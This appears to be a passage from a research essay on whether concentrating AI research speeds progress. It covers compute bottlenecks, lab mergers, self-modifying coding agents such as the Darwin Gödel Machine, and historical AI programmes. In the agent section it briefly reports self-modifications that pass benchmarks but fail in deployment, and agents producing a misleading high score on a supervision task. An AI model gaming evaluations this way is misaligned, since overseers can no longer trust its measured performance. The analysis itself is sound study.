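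Even when r is above 1, progress may accelerate quickly or hardly at all. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so most of the acceleration comes from the initial switch to AI researchers, which Davidson and Houlden expect to make software progress about eight times as fast.

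The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input and can only partly be replaced by labour, the returns to labour alone are a third of r. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes an allowance for this.)

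Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but if it is below 1, progress stalls unless both increase.

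Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same 27 observations. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all. The data were also weak. For example, Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research computing to training computing, for OpenAI in 2024, so they had to assume that the ratio was always one third at every company.

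Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But even with a bottleneck, progress could speed up greatly. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula with σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour could make software progress about 30 times as fast. In July 2026, two researchers at METR reviewed possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

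The time each round of improvement takes could also be a bottleneck. Ord shows that if every round takes a fixed length of time, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. The largest training runs can take three months or more. A merged lab could shorten a run by using more chips, but only as far as the calculations can be done in parallel.

A merger largely avoids the dispute over σ, because it can increase researchers and chips by the same factor.

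### Merging four equal labs

If four equal labs that had shared nothing merged, the new lab would have four times the effort of each original lab. Its research would be 4^0.6 = 2.3 times as fast at λ = 0.6, and four times as fast at λ = 1, which is usually the highest value economists allow.

Labs already learn from one another through papers, job moves and each other's models. Suppose there are four labs, and half of each lab's useful work reaches the other three. Each lab then benefits from 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 labs' worth of effort. Merging them would raise this to 4, which is only 1.6 times as much.

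The merged lab would also not need to train four similar models. At the ratio Whitfill and Wu used, a lab that uses one unit of computing power for research uses three for training, so four labs have 16 units in total. If the merged lab trains one model of the same size, it has 13 units left for research, compared with one at each separate lab. It also has 4 times the staff of one lab. If staff and computing power count equally, as in Davidson and Houlden's central case, total effort is √(4 × 13) ≈ 7.2 times that of one lab.

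| Assumption | Research speed at λ = 0.6 | Research speed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The labs shared nothing before | 2.3 times | 4.0 times |
| Half of each lab's work already reached the others | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Same sharing, and one training run replaces four | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |

The saving in the last row is probably too high, because separate training runs only partly duplicate each other. Each company tries different data and methods, and the others can learn from the results.

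To convert these speeds into months, suppose every lab's staff and chips would double each year with or without the merger. If research becomes m times as fast, the growth equation puts the merged lab's lead in software after one year at

log₂(1 + m(2^λ − 1))/λ − 1 years.

At λ = 0.6 and m = 1.3, this is three months. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power, so three months of software progress equal about six weeks of overall progress.

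In this example the merged lab keeps the old split between research and training, so it can also train a model with four times the computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reported that the largest training runs were growing about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase gives the lab 11 months of growth in computing power at once, which amounts to about five and a half months of overall progress.

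| How the merged lab uses its chips | Lead after a year, λ = 0.6 | Lead after a year, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its training run four times as large | 7 months | 8 months |
| Keeps the run the same size and does more research | 4 months | 6 months |

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, a seven-month lead would mean AI that could complete tasks about four times as long. But a merged lab would gain less if labour can't replace experiments at close to full size. Quadrupling its training run would also quadruple the computing power each of these experiments needs, so the lab could run no more of them than before. It would keep the five and a half months of lead that come from the larger run, but gain almost nothing from its extra researchers.

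In this example, the merged lab's overall lead would level off at nine or ten months however it uses its chips, and λ affects only how quickly the lead approaches that limit. A separate lab whose staff and chips double every year eventually reaches the merged lab's starting size, though by then the merged lab has grown too. The limit depends more on how much the labs already share, and would be about a year and a half if they shared nothing.

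### Larger pools of chips

Published estimates of how much pooling would help are mostly about chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an American national project, funded at a similar share of the economy to the Apollo programme, could carry out a training run with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

Much of that gain came from extra money, which a merger alone wouldn't provide. Private companies have since supplied much of that money. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are now investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. A national project today would therefore add less new money and rely more on combining what companies already have.

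*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a forced merger of this kind. In one ending, the American government makes rival companies sell most of their computing power to the leading company, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The interview answers above suggest that 2.5 times as many chips would make the company's research about 23% faster if its staff stayed the same. If its staff also grew 2.5 times, research would be 73% faster at λ = 0.6. The leader gains less than in the four-lab example because it starts with a large share.

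### What a merger could slow down

These calculations assume that people work as well in the merged lab as in separate labs. Larger organisations tend to have more layers of approval, and merging four sets of software and research plans would take time. A six-month halt during the merger would use up most of a nine-month lead. Even after work resumed, the merged lab's research would be no faster than a separate lab's if bureaucracy reduced the productivity of its staff and chips by 38%. This figure assumes that half of the labs' work was already shared and that the merged lab kept the old split between research and training.

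A merger also gives everyone the same managers. Suppose management can make a lab anywhere from half to one and a half times as productive as normal, with every value equally likely. The best of four separate labs would average 1.3 times normal productivity. If it could also use half of the other three labs' work, it would benefit from about 2.65 normal labs' worth of work. The merged lab would average four normal labs' worth, but there is roughly a one-in-six chance that bad management would leave it below 2.65.

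With separate companies, bad management is also easier to notice and escape. A company that falls behind can see this in its rivals' test results, and researchers who think their employer is pursuing the wrong idea can join a competitor or found one, as Anthropic's founders did. A monopoly's staff would have neither the comparison nor the alternative. Rivalry may also make people work harder, though the TopCoder contests suggest that adding more rivals can have the opposite effect. (A merger would affect safety and the concentration of power too, which could matter more than a few months of speed.)

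Some critics of centralising AI point to nuclear fusion. They argue that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, and that progress became very slow after the field centralised around the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field.

The timing in this account is wrong. Soviet scientists reported unusually good results from a tokamak in 1968, a British team confirmed them the next year, and laboratories elsewhere switched to the design. Over the following three decades, the standard measure of fusion performance rose more than a thousandfold. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. The field made this progress after concentrating on one design, but the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were still each building their own machines.

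The slowdown came later, as governments pooled much of their effort in ITER, a single giant tokamak in France. They signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and now expect it to start running on full fusion fuel in 2039. Pooling may have contributed to the slowdown, but ITER is also far larger than earlier machines, and American spending on fusion had fallen far below its peak around 1980. The history of fusion is therefore a better argument against merging projects than against sharing a design.

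The critics could still be right that an abandoned design would have worked better. In 1986 the American government shut down a different type of machine, a $372 million magnetic mirror, just after construction finished and before anyone had used it for an experiment.

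## Do self-improving programs do better as one line or as a varied population?

Researchers can run the same self-modifying program once with a single lineage and again with many, then compare the results. This makes such programs easier to study than fusion, where nobody can go back and see what would have happened if the magnetic mirror had been switched on.

### A program that changes only what it can prove

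The best-known theoretical design has a single lineage. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an ordinary method for its task, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's own code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the program is doing.
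2. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
4. When it finds one, the program makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the program leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite. A proof that a change beats leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it beats waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls each accepted change globally optimal, given the axioms and the computer's limits. Such a program would have little use for an archive of older versions, since it would make only changes it had proved better than continuing to search.

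The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some helpful changes because it couldn't prove that they help. A real one would also have to ignore any change whose proof took too long to find.

In practice, proving that a change helps is even harder than either limit implies. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code. The tool might help one AI and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. To prove that the tool helps, the program would have to work out from billions of numerical settings how the model will behave on tasks it hasn't seen, and nobody knows how to do that.

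### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proofs with tests. Because a change that tests well can still lead to a dead end, their program also keeps its older versions. It starts from one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that lets the model run commands and rewrite files. The model never changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks parents from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
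2. Each parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The resulting child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. In the main experiment, the strongest agents then try another 140, which makes their scores more reliable.
4. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

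The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20%. By the time it has nine working children, its weight has fallen to 0.05, and the system picks the two about equally often. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it solves every task.

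The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a 50-task sample, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Many of the changes were simple, such as viewing and editing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

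Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

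Without self-modification, the system gained quickly at first, then levelled off 10 or 11 points below the full version. Without the archive, it barely improved. A bad change stayed in the code, and the damaged agent then had to make the next change. Only about a third of the agents produced without the archive could still edit code, compared with half in the full system.

But the version without an archive is a poor model of a single lineage, because a sensible developer would go back to the best version after a bad change. The system in the second row of the table does this, which accounts for 17 of the 27 points that the archive adds on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 on Polyglot. The remaining 10 and 8 points come from also building on agents that weren't the best. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always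 modified the best agent would have missed that route.

The smaller effect is also less certain, because most agents were tested on at most 60 SWE-bench tasks, and a score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points. The Polyglot result is somewhat more certain, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Judging agents by their descendants

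The Darwin machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also improve itself well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each search had finished, they compared the score the system had used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. For the Darwin machine and SICA, an earlier system that builds on the best agent so far, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. Some agents with high scores had descendants that stopped improving, while some weaker agents had descendants that kept improving.

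Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is the share of all tests taken by anyone in the clade that ended in success:

clade score = successes / (successes + failures).

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 6 and 7. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 11 of 30 tests (37%) and B's has passed 17 of 30 (57%), so the new system would usually modify B next. It chooses partly at random, so that clades with few test results still get a chance, and reduces the randomness as the budget runs out.

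The clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues calculated the clade score without the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the clade score's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA. The clade score also adds no information about an agent that has no descendants yet, because it is then just the agent's own score.

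Wang and colleagues proved that a program could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had exact information about how good the best agent in each clade would eventually become. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources.

They also compared the three systems, giving each the same starting agent, the same models and a budget of 800 tests.

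| System | How it chooses a parent | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot | Processor-hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | Best agent so far | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin machine | High score, few children | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley machine | High clade score | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

Here the Darwin machine's wider archive gives it a much smaller lead over building on the best agent than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It leads SICA by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, where repeated errors stopped SICA after it had used only 45% of its budget. On Polyglot, SICA used about a quarter of the Darwin machine's processor time and finished less than two points behind. The Huxley machine did best on both sets of tasks. But it also tests agents one task at a time and can abandon a weak one early, so its better choice of parents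 may not explain all of its lead.

### Separate populations in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies a similar search to other programs. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it. Language models propose changes, and a database stores the results for later rounds to build on. The database combines two older ideas for keeping a population varied (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

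In an island model, several populations evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally. If one island settles early on a mediocre approach, the others can keep exploring, much as researchers in Zollman's sparse networks do. MAP-elites instead sorts programs by features such as length or speed and keeps the best of each kind. A long program then competes only with other long programs and can survive until a later change improves it.

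To test whether building on earlier results helped, Novikov and colleagues gave the language models the same starting program every time. This did clearly worse on both problems they tried. They did not compare several populations with one, so the experiment supports building on earlier results but doesn't show how many populations to keep. They also found that asking for programs that scored well on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that the extra measures bring in programs with different structures, which give the models more varied examples to learn from.

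*AgentGA* (2026) has more direct evidence on both points. It evolves programs for competition problems in several population slots, where each new program must beat the current leader of its slot. Programs that inherited a parent's files won 71% of these contests, while programs written from scratch won 18%. In 13 of 16 runs, the overall lead changed slots at least once. Keeping only the first leader in those runs would have discarded a lineage that later overtook it.

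### One lineage or many at equal cost

A population that beats a single lineage may simply have used more computing power. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) comes closest to a fair test on self-modifying agents. It gave two methods ten revisions each. The linear method always modified the latest agent, while the archive method alternated between modifying the best agent so far and one chosen at random. Both used the same ten tasks to guide the search, and the researchers kept whichever revision scored best on those tasks. The table converts the paper's percentages on new tasks into numbers of tasks solved.

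| Models and test | Linear | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Python tasks (110) | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6, tasks in other languages (60) | 36 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4, Python tasks (110) | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4, tasks in other languages (60) | 44 | 42 |
| Total (340) | 255 | 255 |
| Cost of both searches | $20.94 | $15.43 |

The linear method won three of the four comparisons, but the totals are identical, and the archive cost about a quarter less. In the Darwin machine's results, by contrast, the version without an archive made almost no progress. One likely reason for the difference is that a lineage has fewer chances to go wrong in ten revisions than in 80. Another is that the developers could still choose the best of the ten at the end. Newer models may also break their own code less often. With only one search per method and model, luck could account for any of the differences in the table.

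SelfSearch uses two lineages that share records. Each agent reads how both lineages made their previous changes, then modifies itself without seeing any test scores. The lineages often copied each other. In the sixth round with GPT-5.6, one lineage built a text-search tool and the other built a tool for reading long records, and by the seventh round both had both tools. Sharing let each lineage specialise briefly without losing what the other had learned. Together, the two lineages cost less than either of the single searches with the same models and solved about as many tasks.

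*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of sharing, in which agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip. The researchers ran eight lineages in isolation for 32 hours, then ran another eight on the same total computing budget that exchanged their programs every four hours. The sharing group's best kernel was 4.0%, 5.7% and 12.6% faster on three tasks than the isolated group's best, measured by running time. So lineages do better when they share, but this still doesn't show that eight are better than one, because the test didn't include a single lineage with the whole budget of 256 GPU-hours.

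One comparison gave a single lineage and three population-based systems the same running time, and the single lineage did about 31% better on average. But its agent could read manuals, run tests and fix its own mistakes before submitting anything, whereas the other systems used a language model mainly to write the next candidate. Because the single lineage had a more capable agent, the result is little evidence about whether one lineage works better than many.

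A single lineage can also get variety from a supervisor. In the system built by Chen and colleagues, the supervisor checks for signs that the agent has stalled, reviews the whole run and suggests several new directions. When they switched it off, the final kernel took nearly twice as long to run on one task and 48% longer on another. This suggests that some of the benefit of a population comes from detecting when an approach has stopped working, which a supervisor can also do for a single lineage.

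Populations can lose their variety unless something protects it. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that manages its own search for a better solution to a contest problem. After 19 candidates, the best one had about 90% of the selection weight. Later, eight nearly identical candidates took up six of eight attempts, while an attempt outside that group produced the largest gain of the run. The agent responded by reserving some attempts for neglected branches, and finished with 2.4 times the starting score. *VeRO* (2026), which studies agents that improve other agents, found that the variety of changes dropped sharply after the first phase. When bolder changes failed, the agents often went back to rewording instructions.

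Most of this evidence favours keeping old versions and letting lineages share what they learn. The case for spending much of the budget on lineages that aren't leading is weaker, because it rests mainly on the Darwin machine's own comparison, and the later tests found smaller differences or none. Other recent work tries to get more from the population instead of enlarging it. For instance, *The View from Nowhere* (2026) gives each agent the patterns of success and failure across the whole archive before it makes a change, and reports stronger agents at a lower running cost.

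### From coding agents to a whole new AI

In the Darwin and Huxley machines, every agent in a search shares the same models and descends from the same starting agent. Each search therefore explores many lineages of one design, so even if the archive clearly outperformed a single line, that would be weak evidence about how many designs or companies to back. The experiments could still support a general conclusion about search, but only if the conditions that made variety useful also hold for building a new AI.

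The first condition is that these systems change only the instructions, tools and procedures around the model, which are a limited part of what makes an AI capable. The Darwin machine's starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with a 2024 model and reached 50% after two weeks of self-modification. Yang and colleagues began with a lightly adapted version of that starting agent. With 2026 models, it solved 75% and 82% of a partly overlapping set of tasks before it had modified anything. A newer model can also make earlier changes almost useless. With a newer model, Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent scored 36.8%, and their starting agent scored 35.6%. On SWE-bench, though, the changes helped even more after a similar model swap.

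*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit how they propose improvements, a procedure that was partly fixed in the Darwin machine. *RSI-Opt* (2026) uses a Darwin-style archive to improve agents that write optimisers, the programs that adjust a model's settings during training. Neither creates a new kind of model. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin machine, plans a later phase of work on AI that rewrites its own underlying architecture.

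Trials in these experiments are also far cheaper than the largest training runs. Yang and colleagues produced 20 new agents for $4.03 with DeepSeek's models. If each of the largest training runs took three months, 80 of them, run two at a time as in the Darwin machine, would take ten years. Small models are quicker to train, but their results can mislead researchers about designs that work only at large scale.

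However, the number of trials needed is falling. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals from its language models, where its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Sakana AI says its own later system solved hard optimisation problems with 150 proposals. The problems differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if better models continue to propose better changes, a population of small training runs could become practical, while a population of full-size runs would remain impractical for much longer.

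The search also needs automatic scores. AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require manual experiments. The Darwin machine can discard a broken agent after ten tasks. Developers can score a new AI automatically on many benchmarks, but only after training it, and a good score doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. Sakana AI reports seeing "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment". Anthropic's agents had a similar problem with their high-scoring result on supervising stronger models.

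Wang and colleagues found that current scores poorly predict later ones. This may also be true of whole designs, which would be a reason not to drop a design merely because it is behind. But their remedy of judging a lineage by the results of many descendants would be hard to copy, because a new design for a whole AI may have only two or three successors before its backers have to decide whether to continue.

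One benefit of the archive does carry over cheaply. A company can store the code and trained settings of every model it has built and go back to the previous version if a new one turns out badly. This ability to go back accounted for most of the archive's advantage in the Darwin machine. Keeping a rival design competitive costs much more, because it requires people who understand the design and new training runs, and a stored copy of an old model provides neither.

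All three conditions hold much better for components of an AI than for the whole. The kernels that Chen and colleagues evolved for attention, the Transformer's central calculation, ran up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so an AI helped in a small way to train its successor. In each case, the computer could automatically check a new version and return to the old one if the new one was slower. A single company can run thousands of such trials on its own machines, so this is a reason for it to keep many lineages of its components, but not for having more companies.

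## What happened when AI research backed one big programme?

Most of the evidence about concentrating research on one whole AI design is historical, and each attempt happened only once. Three of the largest programmes from before deep learning all began within three years of one another.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Cyc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and dates | Japan, 1982–1993 | United States, 1983–1993 | United States, from 1984 |
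| Cost | 54 billion yen (about $417 million) | $1.0 billion | About $200 million |
| People | About 100 young engineers | Many university and company teams | About 2,000 person-years |
| Form of concentration | One design: logic programming on special parallel machines | One plan for several technologies that had to work together | One project and one design: common sense written out by hand |

### Japan's logic machines

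Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a computer project that would do more than catch up with the West. According to Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project and whose account appears in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a committee discussed several technologies between 1979 and 1981, including supercomputers and powerful workstations. It took well over a hundred meetings to settle on a plan based on logic programming. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and a rule about grandparents, a logic program can work out that Aiko is Yui's grandmother.

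The technical bet went roughly like this:

1. Tasks such as understanding language or giving legal advice depend on drawing conclusions from large stores of knowledge.
2. A logic program states what is true and leaves the order of many steps open, so different processors can work on different steps at once.
3. Ordinary computers carry out one instruction after another, which makes them a poor fit for this kind of work.
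4. A machine with logical inference as its basic operation would be much faster, and a single logic language could connect the hardware to all the software above it.

The Fifth Generation Computer Project aimed to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. A new institute, ICOT, did the work, mostly with engineers on loan from computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at 54.15 billion yen.

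The committee chose logic programming before anyone had tested it on this scale. Furukawa says there had been no systematic research based on Prolog, the main logic programming language, before the project. The researchers then found that Prolog had no way to express steps that run at the same time, so they studied newer languages from abroad and designed their own, KL1. According to *What is PIM?*, ICOT developed five versions of its parallel machine to compare different kinds of hardware. But all five were logic machines built to run KL1, so they all depended on logic programming, the assumption most likely to be wrong.

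ICOT reached its speed target. In their evaluation, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported a measured speed of 150 million inferences per second and called KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the computer manufacturers that had supplied ICOT's staff became disenchanted with a language few of their customers used.

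Ordinary computers were also catching up. A Prolog program constantly checks what type of data it is handling and follows chains of references to find values. Special chips can do this in fewer steps, but a compiler can often work out in advance that a check is unnecessary and leave it out, which helps on any chip. Van Roy (1993) reports measurements in which special features for Prolog made programs 1.6 times as fast on a European machine and 1.7 times as fast on a chip from the University of California, Berkeley. By 1990, a better compiler called Parma let an ordinary processor run Prolog somewhat faster than the Berkeley chip could at the same clock speed.

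Even without better compilers, ordinary processors would overcome a 1.7-fold speed disadvantage in about 14 months if they doubled in speed every 18 months. ICOT's second and third single-user machines came out four years apart, and the third was two to three times as fast as the second. Ordinary processors improving at that rate would have become six times as fast over the same period. Van Roy (1995) reported that work on Prolog hardware had died down.

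Much of ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's machines, so it was hard for anyone else to use. The government therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary UNIX computers. *KLIC version 1* describes the resulting system, which could efficiently run programs that had once needed special hardware.

The hardware problem came from the design and would have arisen however many other projects Japan had funded. Concentrating on that design made the problem worse, because a decade of software depended on machines that were losing their advantage. Some other problems came from how the ministry set up the project. Haridi and Sundström argue in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that with a fixed ten-year limit and temporary staff, ICOT couldn't get the most out of both its scientific and its industrial work.

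Japanese research as a whole was much less concentrated than the project. *Introduction to the fifth generation* mentions national projects in supercomputing and robotics that ran at the same time. ICOT spent about 7 billion yen a year at its peak, while *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the electronics industry's research spending in 1990 at 2,150 billion yen, about 300 times as much.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, called the project "an outstanding success" in Bibel (1992), *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, mainly because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel wasn't neutral, because he had shared the vision of ICOT's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that the purpose was to develop basic technology and that companies could pursue short-term benefits on their own.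 By that standard, the lack of products matters less, and the parallel computing experience that roughly 100 engineers gained counts in the project's favour. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* also claims that parallel processing made some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor could. That comparison supports using many processors but doesn't show whether they had to be specialised.

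A race between ICOT's first machine and an ordinary computer in 1984 might have settled little, because nobody yet had the compilers that later showed what ordinary processors could do. A small team that kept improving compilers for ordinary computers, and compared the results with ICOT's machines every year, would have given much better warning of the problem. ICOT did publish such a comparison, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, but by then the main project had been over for more than a year. ICOT could have tested usefulness sooner by giving the same task, such as answering questions about a set of documents, to a team using logic programming and a team using something else, and letting potential customers judge the results.

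### The American plan to connect everything

The Japanese project alarmed members of the US Congress, and this helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's main funder of risky research, get money for its own programme. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the programme's history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their study but withdrew its support before they finished.

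Strategic Computing supported work at several levels of computing rather than backing one way of building AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. The bottom level was shared services, such as chip manufacturing for researchers. The next levels were better chips, new computer architectures, and AI software for vision, speech, language and expert advice, with machine intelligence at the top. Progress at each level was supposed to make the next one possible.

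Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for things they could use, so he added three applications with timetables: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn saw little point in such promises, because nobody could know what the technology would be able to do. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable without resolving the conflict between them.

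The vehicle shows how much had to go right. It needed vision software to find the road, an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from human specialists) to plan its route, a computer fast enough to run both, and chips for the computer. If each of the four had a 70% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance of having all four was

0.7⁴ = 24%.

This is the reverse of backing rival designs, where one success is enough. In Strategic Computing, one failure could hold up everything above it.

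Two of the four parts failed. The programme's researchers wanted an expert system that could handle any subject, but they couldn't get its main abilities, such as following chains of rules and reasoning under uncertainty, to work together in one program. Vision software couldn't reliably turn millions of data points into a picture of the scene. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before either could meet the plan's goals.

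Management made things worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management system on the programme, none of which lasted. Lynn Conway's job was to turn Kahn and Cooper's ideas into one workable plan, but all three left within months of each other in 1985. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, then proposed making a single contractor responsible for joining the software together, but he left too. A later director, Jack Schwartz, didn't believe anyone could coordinate such a complex technology, and he cut support for expert systems because they were making little progress. The cuts may have been a sensible use of money, but the applications couldn't work without expert systems.

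Many parts of the programme succeeded. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and the navy received two working planning systems. Researchers built parallel computers that solved real problems. A chip-making service called MOSIS let university researchers have their own designs manufactured, which also trained people. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, software for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI.

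*Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, says it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure". Roland and Shiman agree that the money probably did as much good as it does in any government research programme. But they conclude that Strategic Computing failed at what made it distinctive, connecting the parts. They contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, where engineers already had most of the parts or were close to having them. Strategic Computing had to invent its parts first, and nobody could plan how to connect parts that might never exist.

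The failure to build a thinking machine is therefore better evidence about tying many uncertain technologies to one plan than about any single design. Gwern suggests a third explanation in *ARPA and SCI*, that many of the goals were premature, in which case better management and different designs might have failed too.

DARPA's money did create a narrower concentration in the computer market. The agency favoured two makers of parallel computers, Intel and Thinking Machines, which together held about two-thirds of the market. In 1993 congressional auditors reported that DARPA had overemphasised hardware and hadn't taken part in any major purchase from the two companies' rivals. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year, and some people blamed DARPA for sheltering it from ordinary customers for too long.

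Even such a broad programme could miss technologies that later mattered. DARPA left out computer networking at first, though Kahn had wanted to include it. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI models, influenced the programme in the late 1980s as "the new connectionism", but Roland and Shiman write that the approach lost importance before the programme ended.

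In 1984 or 1985, before promising the army a vehicle, DARPA could have tested a small version of the whole system by asking several teams to make vision and planning software work together on one simple task, such as steering a cart around a car park. Stephen Squires, who eventually led the programme's computing work, used a similar method for parallel computers. He gave small sums to many new ideas and larger sums only to projects that showed they could work on a larger scale. This was close to what Nelson had recommended for aircraft, and it produced some of the programme's best results.

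### Cyc and the learning threshold

Cyc grew out of two earlier programs by Douglas Lenat that stopped making progress. The first, AM, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers but then found less and less of interest. The second, Eurisko, could also invent new rules, including rules for inventing rules, which made it an early attempt at recursive self-improvement. It stalled too, even though Lenat checked its results every morning and removed the rules he thought were bad.

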